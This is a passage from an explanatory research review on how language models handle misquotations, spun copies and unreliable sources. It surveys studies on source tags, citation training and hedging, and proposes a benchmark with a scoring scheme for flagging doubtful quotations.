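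A search that returns several copies of one misquotation could have the same effect. Removing near-duplicates from the training data would not prevent this, because the copies are in the prompt. However, Schuster and colleagues used identical tables and did not test paraphrased copies. Spun articles differ in wording, so their effect could be weaker, although a language model would usually keep the same wrong name in every rewrite.

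An instruction to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition reduced the problem, but in most cases it didn't restore the original ranking. Additional training worked better. The researchers trained a copy of Gemma 3, a model with 4 billion parameters, to answer a prompt with a repeated table as the original model had answered the same prompt without the repetition. The quantity to minimize was

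0.2 × (difference from the original model without repetition) + 0.8 × (difference from it with repetition).

The first part keeps the model from changing its ordinary answers. Together with a prompt about credibility, this training cut the effect of repetition by 79% when the model had to choose between a government agency and a table without a source. The model kept about 73% of its original preference for the agency. It had trained only on newspapers and individuals, so the improvement carried over to other kinds of sources.

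When Schuster and colleagues added the option "Can't be answered", seven of the 13 models gave it a probability below 3% in the version without sources, even though the two tables were equally plausible. Some larger models did better. Qwen2.5 32B gave the option 59%, but this fell to 46% when the sources were added.

All of these results come from small, artificial problems. The models had to pick an option without reasoning first, and none of them is a current leading model. A model that works through its sources step by step might notice that two tables are the same.

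### Recognizing a bad source and using it anyway

In *The SMeL Test*, Ahdritz and Kleiman (2025) examined whether models ignore sources that no careful reader would rely on. They used GPT-4o to write documents about invented government agencies, crimes and natural disasters. The documents imitate the styles of sources ranging from the Encyclopaedia Britannica and The New York Times to fan fiction, and each has a matching web address. Every prompt warned the model being tested to disregard untrustworthy sources and included some irrelevant pages.

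These are the failure rates in percent when the bad source was fan fiction and the good one, if there was one, was an article in the style of The New York Times:

| Task | GPT-4o | o3 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse to answer from fan fiction alone | 99.8 | 99.8 | 71.3 |
| Choose the newspaper's answer when the two disagree | 28.3 | 8.0 | 9.3 |
| Leave the fan fiction's fact out of a summary | 45.7 | 56.2 | 10.0 |

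OpenAI's o3, which reasons before it answers, usually picked the newspaper when the two sources disagreed, so it could tell them apart. When only the fan fiction had an answer, o3 nearly always repeated it. A model is in the same position when an altered quotation appears on a single rewritten page, because no other page contradicts it, and the rewritten page looks far more trustworthy than fan fiction.

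The models could identify the better sources when asked directly. In one example, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote in its reasoning that fan fiction is creative writing, not a factual source. Its summary still mentioned a "Climate Resilience Grant Program" that appeared only in the fan fiction.

Ahdritz and Kleiman also used 413 pairs of real news articles, one from Reuters and one from a website that fact-checkers had marked as unreliable. A language model added a harmless detail to both articles, such as the color of a politician's shirt, but made it different in each. GPT-4o failed to give the Reuters version in 28.8% of cases, compared with an average of 20.3% for the invented documents. The real articles were closer to each other in style, which probably made the unreliable source harder to recognize. These pairs resemble reworded news more than a pairing of a newspaper article with fan fiction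 does.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's failure rate on the real articles was 24%, but the test counts "I don't know" as a failure, and the model gave that answer in 22% of cases. It gave a wrong answer in only about 2%. In one case it explained that the documents disagreed about the shirt and that the Reuters article was more trustworthy. If the disagreement were about a quotation, such an explanation would usefully alert readers to it, which is much better than a confident wrong answer.

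Every model in the test is now at least one generation old, and those that reasoned usually did better. The failure rates probably overstate how easily the best current models mistake fan fiction for fact, but they may be a better guide to how models treat a plausible news site.

### Telling the reader that sources disagree

An answer can have a source for every statement and still hide a disagreement. ConflictScore is a measure of how often this happens. Software splits an answer into separate claims and compares each claim with each document. A document can support the claim, contradict it or be irrelevant. The main score is the share of claims that at least one document supports and at least one contradicts. A second score measures how one-sided the disagreement is:

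contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents),

averaged over all the claims. Lower is better for both.

Suppose three pages credit a remark to Helen Marsh and one credits it to Helen Swamp. The claim "Marsh said it" counts as disputed, and its second score is 1/4, while the second score for "Swamp said it" is 3/4. A document counts as support even if it backs only part of a claim, so all four pages support the claim "most pages credit Marsh, but one credits Swamp", which scores zero.

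On 2,293 test examples, the software detected 90% of the disagreements and correctly passed 98% of the examples that had none. Liu and colleagues checked 50 apparent errors and found that the test's own answer was wrong in 28 of them.

They then gave models documents that disagreed about 100 contested questions, such as whether infinite scrolling is good web design, and asked for a short report on each subject. The share of disputed claims was high with every prompt:

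| Model | No special instruction | Asked to hedge | Given detailed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 51.3% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.4-Nano | 52.7% | 51.0% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-32B | 53.9% | 52.0% | 55.8% |

Under the detailed rules, the models were to avoid definite claims unless the sources agreed, attribute information, and point out conflicts. Results were hardly better with these rules than without them, and slightly worse for Qwen3.

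Liu and colleagues suggest that the scoring method may help explain the disappointing scores for the detailed rules. A careful writer would report a disputed quotation by saying that one site credits Marsh and another credits Swamp, but the software may split that sentence into two claims, each of which some document contradicts. The table is therefore weak evidence that models ignore such instructions.

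The measure was more clearly useful as feedback. On TruthfulQA, the researchers told each model which of its claims the search results disputed and had it answer again. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's score rose from 84.9% to 89.0%. An ordinary instruction to pay attention to the evidence raised it to 86.8%, so the feedback itself helped. On the questions with a conflict, Gemini corrected 37 of its 50 wrong answers and changed 5 of its 171 right answers to wrong ones. The other three models improved less.

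One of the answers that feedback spoiled was about whether chewing gum is illegal in Singapore. The model had correctly answered that only importing and selling it are illegal. After the feedback, it changed its answer because several seemingly authoritative pages said that chewing it was illegal too. ConflictScore treats all documents as equally reliable, so here too, 20 copies of a misquotation could outweigh one correct transcript.

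### What assistants do with real news

The tests above use prepared documents. *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC, examines how assistants handle the news using their own search results. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries checked the answers. The study followed a smaller one by the BBC.

The journalists put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025, with a request to use their own organization's reporting where possible. Of the 2,709 answers they evaluated, 45% had at least one significant problem. These are the shares with significant problems of particular kinds:

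| Problem | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Sourcing, such as a claim that isn't in the cited source | 31% |
| Accuracy, including the accuracy of quotations | 20% |
| Missing context | 14% |

For quotations, the journalists checked whether the words matched the cited source and whether the answer named the right speaker. The 20% also covers wrong dates, numbers and other facts, so the share of answers with a seriously wrong quotation must be lower. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72% of its answers, compared with 24% for ChatGPT and 15% for the other two assistants.

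When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute, Gemini quoted a comedy segment from the station as if it were news. It changed the tense of the quoted sentence and added "non, non" at the end. It also linked to a Telegraph video that contained none of the quoted material. The EBU and BBC report compares the quotation with Radio France's own transcript but doesn't establish what text Gemini had read, so the extra words could conceivably come from a different transcript.

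Assistants also falsely attribute statements to news organizations. According to heise online's *European Broadcasting Union*, Perplexity claimed that the German news program Tagesschau describes Viktor Orbán's rule as authoritarian and illiberal, but the source it cited contained no such description.

Heise online reports that the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% in the earlier BBC study to 37% in the new one. The 37% figure is lower than the new study's overall 45%, so it presumably covers only the part that is comparable with the earlier study. Refusals also fell, from 3% to 0.5% of questions, which is an improvement only if the additional answers are correct.

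These appear to be the latest figures. The EBU (2025) was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but in July 2026 it was still citing the October 2025 results, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026). The assistants have changed a great deal since the journalists tested them. A newer audit by Reporters Without Borders, reported in Euronews' *AI serves up content from Russia's sanctioned state outlets, RSF finds* (2026), suggests that the assistants' choice of sources is still a problem, but it did not count altered quotations.

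### Tracing an assistant's error

An assistant's wrong answer can be hard to trace because training, search and the writing of the answer all contribute to it. In late May 2025, ChatGPT still named Francis as the current pope, more than a month after his death. Old training text is a likely cause, since nearly everything in it about the current pope would have been about Francis. Copilot made the same mistake but gave the date of Francis's death in the same answer. It had the information it needed, so at least part of the error arose when it wrote the answer.

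Another example resembles the work of a synonym spinner. ChatGPT wrote that the French politician Jordan Bardella lacked "experience", while the source, according to the Spanish broadcaster RTVE, suggested that he lacked "preparation". The right word was in the cited source, so a spun page in the training data is an unlikely explanation. Altered quotations can therefore appear in a chatbot's answers even if its training data contains none.

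The SMeL Test and *Whose Facts Win?* used invented facts, so no model could have learned the wrong answers in training. Training may still have taught models to copy whatever is in the prompt. Ahdritz and Kleiman point out that models train on a mix of documents that aren't labeled by source, which gives them little practice in treating sources differently.

AttriBench does not show whether GPT-5.1's wrong names are misattributions from the web or guesses. To find out, researchers would have to search a training corpus for each quotation next to the wrong name. Berman and colleagues have already used a searchable index of the open corpus Dolma to count how often authors' names appear, but not to look up the wrong answers.

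The broadcasters' audit would miss the error most relevant to article spinning. If an assistant quotes a spun article word for word and links to it, the quotation matches the cited source and counts as accurate. This probably didn't happen often in the test because the journalists asked for their own organizations' reporting, which ordinary users don't do.

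## Training and testing models to flag doubtful quotations

A model can flag a wrong quotation only if its training or its search results give it a reason to. Developers can provide that reason in several ways, such as weighting the training data differently or rewarding the model for answering "I don't know" when it lacks the information. Researchers have tried versions of most of these methods, but on invented biographies, trivia and encyclopedia articles rather than on misquotations.

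### Counting copies of an article once

Spun articles gain influence in training because each copy counts as a separate page. A developer could group the pages that come from the same original and weight each page in a group of k by 1/k in the training loss. The group then counts as much as one page, and the developer doesn't have to decide which version to keep.

In the earlier example, 60 separately written pages credit a quotation to Helen Marsh, and 20 copies of one article credit it to Helen Swamp. The benefit depends on how accurately the software groups them:

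| Grouping | Weight of correct pages | Weight of wrong pages | Share of the wrong name |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 20 | 25% |
| Finds all 20 copies | 60 | 1 | 1.6% |
| Finds 15 of the 20 copies | 60 | 6 | 9.1% |
| Finds 15 copies, but also merges 30 of the correct pages | 31 | 6 | 16.2% |

The mistake in the last row is easy to make, because honest reports of the same speech also share names and quotations.

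Grouping also has to reduce the total amount of training on a story. *Believe It or Not* found that models trained on false documents learned the more plausible claims about as well from fewer different documents repeated more often. Keeping one copy out of 20 and training on it 20 times would therefore achieve little.

In the same experiments, models usually learned false claims after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, far more than 20 copies. Most of those claims contradicted something the model had already learned, so an obscure misquotation may need far fewer.

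Under this weighting, an obscure but correct quotation that survives only in 20 copies of one report counts once, so the model may never learn it. That may be an acceptable loss, because the model can at least flag a quotation it hasn't learned.

### Keeping quotations fixed during rewriting

Current faithfulness rewards are too coarse to protect quotations, so developers would have to lock each quotation and its speaker's name before rewriting a page, or check them afterwards.

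A rewrite with no quotations satisfies a rule that every quotation in it must match the page word for word, so a rewriter trained with that rule might learn to drop quotations. The check should also count how many of the page's quotations the rewrite keeps and attributes to the right speaker. Indirect speech could count as a partial success, because "Marsh could not promise a safe crossing" isn't presented as her exact words.

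Locking should also help the model learn a quotation's exact words when a developer rewrites the same page several times, because the quotation stays the same while the surrounding text varies. It would also preserve errors on the page, such as "Helen Swamp".

### Source tags

A source tag gives the model information about where a document comes from. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, describe a method called MeCo that adds web addresses:

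1. For the first 90% of training, software puts the site's domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before each document.
2. The model can use the domain to predict the document, but it doesn't train on predicting the domain itself. The loss becomes −log p(next token | source tag, tokens before it).
3. For the last 10%, the model trains on documents without tags, so that it also works when a user's question has none.

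A model trained on text tagged by site could in principle learn that "Swamp" follows "Helen" on one spam site and "Marsh" follows it everywhere else. It is less clear how the model would respond when a user asks about the quotation without a tag, since it would then have to combine what it learned from all the sites.

Gao and colleagues trained models with 1.6 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens and averaged their scores on ten tests:

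| Tag | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 55.7 |
| None, but 240 billion tokens | 56.7 |
| Web domain | 56.7 |
| Random string in place of each domain | 56.7 |
| Only the domain ending, such as "org" | 56.2 |
| Topic, written by a language model | 56.6 |
| Web domain, without the final tag-free phase | 50.3 |

When MeCo tagged training documents with their web domains, the model matched one trained on 50% more text. Replacing the domains with random strings worked equally well, so the model didn't need to recognize Wikipedia's name. Gao and colleagues conclude that the tags help mainly by grouping documents. Grouping by site would not expose article spinning, because 20 copies on 20 sites would get 20 different tags. The differences are small and come from single training runs, though MeCo improved scores at all four model sizes and on all three web collections tested.

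Tags can influence answers too. On a test of common-sense questions, the model scored 54.7% without an address in the prompt, 60.9% with the address of a trivia site, and 53.6% with the address of the forum 4chan. The model may simply be imitating the kind of text it associates with each site. The test didn't require it to choose between two sites that disagreed.

Results differ on which tags help. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025) trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of educational web text. The model trained with full web addresses matched the untagged model's average score after 60 billion tokens. Quality scores and topic labels did not speed up training in this way, and adding quality scores to the addresses cancelled the benefit.

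The advantage of addresses also depended on the prompt. With five worked examples in the prompt, the average score was 47.8 with addresses and 46.7 without. With no examples, which is how people normally ask a chatbot about a quotation, the scores were 46.9 and 46.7. Fan and colleagues did not reproduce MeCo's gain, possibly because their data, model and evaluation software differed.

Fan, Hashemi and colleagues then found in *Beyond URLs* (2025) that quality scores do help if they are precise enough. The previous study used scores rounded to whole numbers, which left only three levels. Scores with one decimal place sped up training about as much as web addresses did. Using both helped early on but brought no lasting benefit.

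"Quality" in these studies means a classifier's estimate of educational value, so even a precise score doesn't measure whether a page quotes people correctly. *Beyond URLs* also suggests that the last part of a URL often summarizes the page, which makes the text easier to predict. That would speed up training without teaching the model anything about reliability.

All three studies measured how much text a model needs to reach a certain score. They did not test whether the model judges sources better. MeCo's score on TruthfulQA rose from 35.2 to 38.5, but more training without tags also raised it to 37.8.

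### Learning which sources to trust

A tag would be more useful for quotations if the model learned less from unreliable sources. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) tested whether models do this in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, using facts about famous people and replacing most of their names with random strings.

In the first stage, the model trained on statements that linked a string to a person, such as "xyz" to Cleopatra, and on questions and answers about the same string. Each statement started with one of two random tags. Statements with the first tag always agreed with the answers, and statements with the second never did. In the second stage, the model trained on new statements, some with the first tag and some with the second, but without questions and answers.

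The model then did better on questions about people whose new statements had the reliable tag. It had learned which tag to rely on and applied this to new information. The effect was small and first became noticeable in models with a billion parameters. It weakened when the tags were less consistent, as they would be for a spam site that copies mostly accurate news.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues have no explanation for one result that didn't fit the others. When asked directly which person a string stood for, the model did better with a completely new tag than with the one it had learned to rely on.

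The second tag in effect meant "the following is untrue", so the experiment also bears on text that labels a claim as false. The model still learned something from the statements with this tag. After the first stage, its answers about the people in them were slightly worse than its answers about people it had seen no statements about. This agrees with the earlier experiments in which models accepted claims from documents that explicitly denied them. Labelling a false quotation can reduce what a model learns from it, but leaving the quotation out is safer.

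Citing a respected source in a text may not affect how well a model learns the text's claims. *Believe It or Not* tested versions of its false documents that cited well-known people and institutions, invented ones, or none, and models learned the claims about equally well each time. The result probably differs from that of the experiment with source tags because nothing in this additional training connected any institution with accuracy, whereas the tags predicted which statements were right. To benefit from source tags, a model probably needs many examples that let it compare what a source published with other evidence.

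### Citing the training document

A model could cite the source where it learned a quotation instead of judging that source itself. In *Source-Aware Training Enables Knowledge Attribution in Language Models*, Khalifa, Wadden and colleagues (2024) generated 100,000 short documents about invented people and gave each document a label made from parts of the surnames in it. They trained a model with 1.1 billion parameters on the labeled documents, then trained it to answer questions and cite labels. The training questions covered half of the documents, and the main test covered the other half.

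Putting the label once at the start or end of a document worked poorly. With the label after every sentence, the model answered 88.8% of the test questions correctly and cited the right document for 47.3% of those, so about 42% of all answers were right and had the right citation. The repeated labels increased the training text by about 80% and made the model worse at predicting ordinary prose. A label at the end of the document was enough if the model wrote out the rest of the document before citing it, but this made its answers longer.

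Each fact appeared in only one document, so the model never had to choose between an original and its copies. Software also prevented it from citing labels that didn't exist.

The method barely worked on real documents. In *Cite Pretrain*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia, Common Crawl, scientific papers and newly written documents, using titles as labels. On questions about scientific papers, 2.4% of its citations were correct when the title came at the end of each training document, and 2.5% when the title came after each fact.

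They then added generated questions that trained the model to go from a document to its facts and from a fact to its document. This raised the figure to 32.6%. The generated text was about seven times as long as the original collection. Without such training, GPT-4.1 answered the same questions far better but gave no correct citations, although it was not restricted to titles in the collection.

Extra repetition helped the model memorize the titles of the newly written documents, but not use them to cite its sources. Given a document's full text, the model could name the title 75% of the time, up from 27%. Its accuracy at naming the source of its own answer fell from 7.8% to 6%.

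If a model learned a wrong quotation from the Swamp article, citing that article is still accurate. The reader can at least open the page, see what kind of site it is and look for the original. But *Cite Pretrain* merges near-duplicates under a single title, so if spun copies shared a title, the reader could not tell from the citation which version the model had learned.

### Training models to quote word for word

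Zhang, Marone and colleagues (2024), in *Verifiable by Design*, trained models to reuse exact passages from Wikipedia, so that software could check the wording. Their method, Quote-Tuning, has three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to each question.
2. Software scores each answer and selects a pair of similar length in which one answer quotes considerably more than the other.
3. Further training makes the answer with more quoted text more likely and the other one less likely.

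The score is

number of 25-character sequences that also appear in Wikipedia / number of all 25-character sequences in the answer.

Training raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model from 34.9% to 54.5% on questions that people had typed into Google. It raised a related model's score from 25.7% to 59.2% on continuing Wikipedia articles. In one example, the original model named LeBron James as the basketball player with the most MVP awards. After training, it correctly named Kareem Abdul-Jabbar, partly in Wikipedia's words. Scores on general ability tests fell by less than two points.

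The score measures how much text is copied, regardless of who said it. Suppose an answer of 1,000 characters comes entirely from Wikipedia and names Helen Marsh once, as the speaker of a quotation. The answer contains 976 sequences of 25 characters, and if "Marsh" is changed to "Swamp", 29 of them no longer match. The score drops only from 100% to 97%, even though the quotation now has the wrong speaker. Many short matches can also score as high as one long passage, a weakness that Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

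For spoken quotations, Wikipedia is usually a secondhand source. Training would be better if it used transcripts and original publications, and rewarded the model only when both the words and the speaker match. Much of that material is copyrighted or contains personal information, and Zhang and colleagues advise using only trusted public sources because of those risks.

### Training models to hedge

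A model that has no reliable version of a quotation can at best flag that it lacks one. *It's All Training* (2026) describes SYNTH, a training corpus of almost 80 billion tokens that the French company Pleias and several universities generated from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. One fifth of the generated questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedged answer. Without these questions, every example would have a confident answer, and a model trained on SYNTH would learn to always give one.

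SYNTH also includes written reasoning before the answers, with special symbols for certainty and uncertainty. To test the symbols, the researchers asked four models what they knew about various Wikipedia subjects. Another model split the answers into separate facts and checked each against the article. This is the average share of facts that the article supported:

| Parameters | Mostly certainty symbols | Mostly uncertainty symbols |
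|---|---|---|
| 56 million | 17% | 17% |
| 350 million | 35% | 25% |
| 600 million | 44% | 40% |
| 13 billion, about 1 billion active at a time | 50% | 41% |

In the three larger models, the symbols carried some information, but a gap of 4 to 10 points is too small for a reader to know which answers to trust. The percentages count a fact as unsupported if the article didn't mention it, so the true accuracy is probably higher.

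The largest model was better at recognizing subjects missing from its training articles. It declined to answer for 67% of 600 such subjects, compared with 20% of the subjects that were included. But when it answered about the missing subjects, only 62% of the checkable facts were right, compared with 82% for the included ones. A web-trained model with as many active parameters declined for only 7% of the same missing subjects, and 81% of its checkable facts were right. Its training data probably covered many of those subjects, so the comparison doesn't show which training method is better.

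Retraining the 600-million-parameter model without the written reasoning lowered its TruthfulQA score by about nine points. The reasoning contains much more than uncertainty symbols, so the symbols may not have caused the drop.

The main problem with using this kind of training for quotations is that it teaches a model to notice missing knowledge, and a model that has seen the same misattribution on 20 pages may be confident in it. In *Believe It or Not*, telling models that they had just been trained on something false, and asking them to rely on common sense, only slightly reduced how often they gave the false answer. Models gave up absurd claims most easily, such as a wrong law of gravity, but most misquotations are far more plausible than that.

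### A proposed test

Testing whether any of this helps would require quotations whose origins people have checked. AttriBench leaves out quotations that appear under several names, which are the most useful cases for this test. The following design is a proposal.

Checkers collect 100 sound quotations and 100 bad ones and compare each with a primary document, such as a recording, an official transcript or the original publication:

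| Kind of quotation | What the checkers find | Best response |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | The words and the speaker match | Confirm it and name the primary document |
| Altered | The speaker said something similar in different words | Give the correct words, or flag the wording |
| Misattributed | Another person said it | Name the right speaker, or flag the attribution |
| Untraceable | A search of agreed length finds no primary document | Call it unconfirmed, without calling it fake |

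The bad quotations should come from real web pages, because a model can't have learned an error that the checkers made up. The sound quotations should be similar to the bad ones in subject, length and number of search results, so that a model can't score well by flagging everything obscure. Famous misquotations should be left out because so many pages correct them.

Each quotation needs two prompts in separate conversations. One is a question about whether Helen Marsh said these words, and the other is a request for a short paragraph about the ferry crossing that includes her quotation. The first prompt already suggests that something may be wrong, while the second is closer to how a journalist or student might pass on an error without noticing.

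The test runs each prompt with and without web search. Live search shows what users would get, but its results change from day to day, so the test also needs a fixed set of saved pages. One version has the primary document and several reworded copies, and another has only the copies. If the model confirms a misquotation when it has only the copies, it has treated their repetition of the quotation as proof that the quotation is accurate.

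If a model answers correctly without search but incorrectly with it, it either misjudged which pages were reliable or judged them correctly and failed to act on that judgment. A further prompt asking which of the saved pages is most reliable can separate these cases. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) describes an existing benchmark, Learn2Discern, that makes the same distinction. Models often fail to act on a correct judgment. In the SMeL Test, Ahdritz and Kleiman found that o3 included a fact from a Reddit-style page in 87% of its summaries, even when the prompt also contained a more reliable source.

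Telling a model that a source is unreliable may not be enough to stop the model from following it. *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) tested two models on multiple-choice questions after showing them a predictor's answer. The models moved towards that answer even when the prompt gave the predictor's reliability as 0%, which should have ruled the answer out.

### Scoring the answers

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer costs 3, and a flag scores 0. The prompt should state these rules, because the model can't otherwise know how cautious to be. If it has a probability p of being right, the expected score for answering is

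p − 3(1 − p) = 4p − 3,

which is above zero only if p is more than 75%. A model that is 60% sure loses 0.6 points on average by answering, and one that is 90% sure gains 0.6. For a penalty of c points, the threshold is c / (1 + c), so a penalty of 9 would require 90% confidence.

Under these rules, GPT-5.1's direct answers on AttriBench would score about −154 points per 100 quotations. Flagging every quotation would score much higher, at 0, but would be useless to anyone with a sound quotation. A developer who used these points as a training reward could end up with a model that flags everything.

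The score therefore also has to include false alarms. In this comparison, each model either repeats a quotation as genuine or flags it, and it makes an error if it repeats a bad quotation or flags a sound one.

| | Model A | Model B | Flags everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad quotations flagged, out of 100 | 80 | 60 | 100 |
| Sound quotations flagged, out of 100 | 60 | 5 | 100 |
| Difference | 20 | 55 | 0 |
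| Share of flags that are right | 57% | 92% | 50% |
| Points for 100 bad and 100 sound quotations | −20 | −25 | 0 |
| Points for 20 bad and 180 sound quotations | 60 | 147 | 0 |

Model A catches more of the bad quotations, but Model B is much better at telling bad quotations from sound ones. Model B passes 40 bad quotations and 95 sound ones. Flagging a random half of these as well would bring its total to 80 bad quotations, as many as Model A flags, but only about 53 sound ones, compared with Model A's 60.

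Model A still scores slightly higher when half of the quotations are bad, because repeating a bad quotation loses three points, while flagging a sound one only misses out on one. Model B scores higher when fewer than about 48% are bad. The true share in everyday use is unknown but presumably much lower. If one quotation in ten is bad, 57% of Model B's flags are right, compared with 13% of Model A's, so users of Model A would soon learn to ignore its flags.

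The results should therefore give the flag rates for both good and bad quotations, along with the points a model would earn at several proportions of bad quotations. If a model attached a disclaimer to every answer, every answer would count as flagged, so both rates would be 100% and the model would get no credit for telling good quotations from bad ones.

A set of 200 quotations is large enough for a first comparison but too small for separate results on each type of error. With 33 misattributed quotations, a flag rate of 60% has a margin of error of about 17 percentage points. With 300 such quotations, the margin falls to about 6 points. Some of the quotations would also have to stay private, because once the answers are online, a model can find them in a search or learn them in training.
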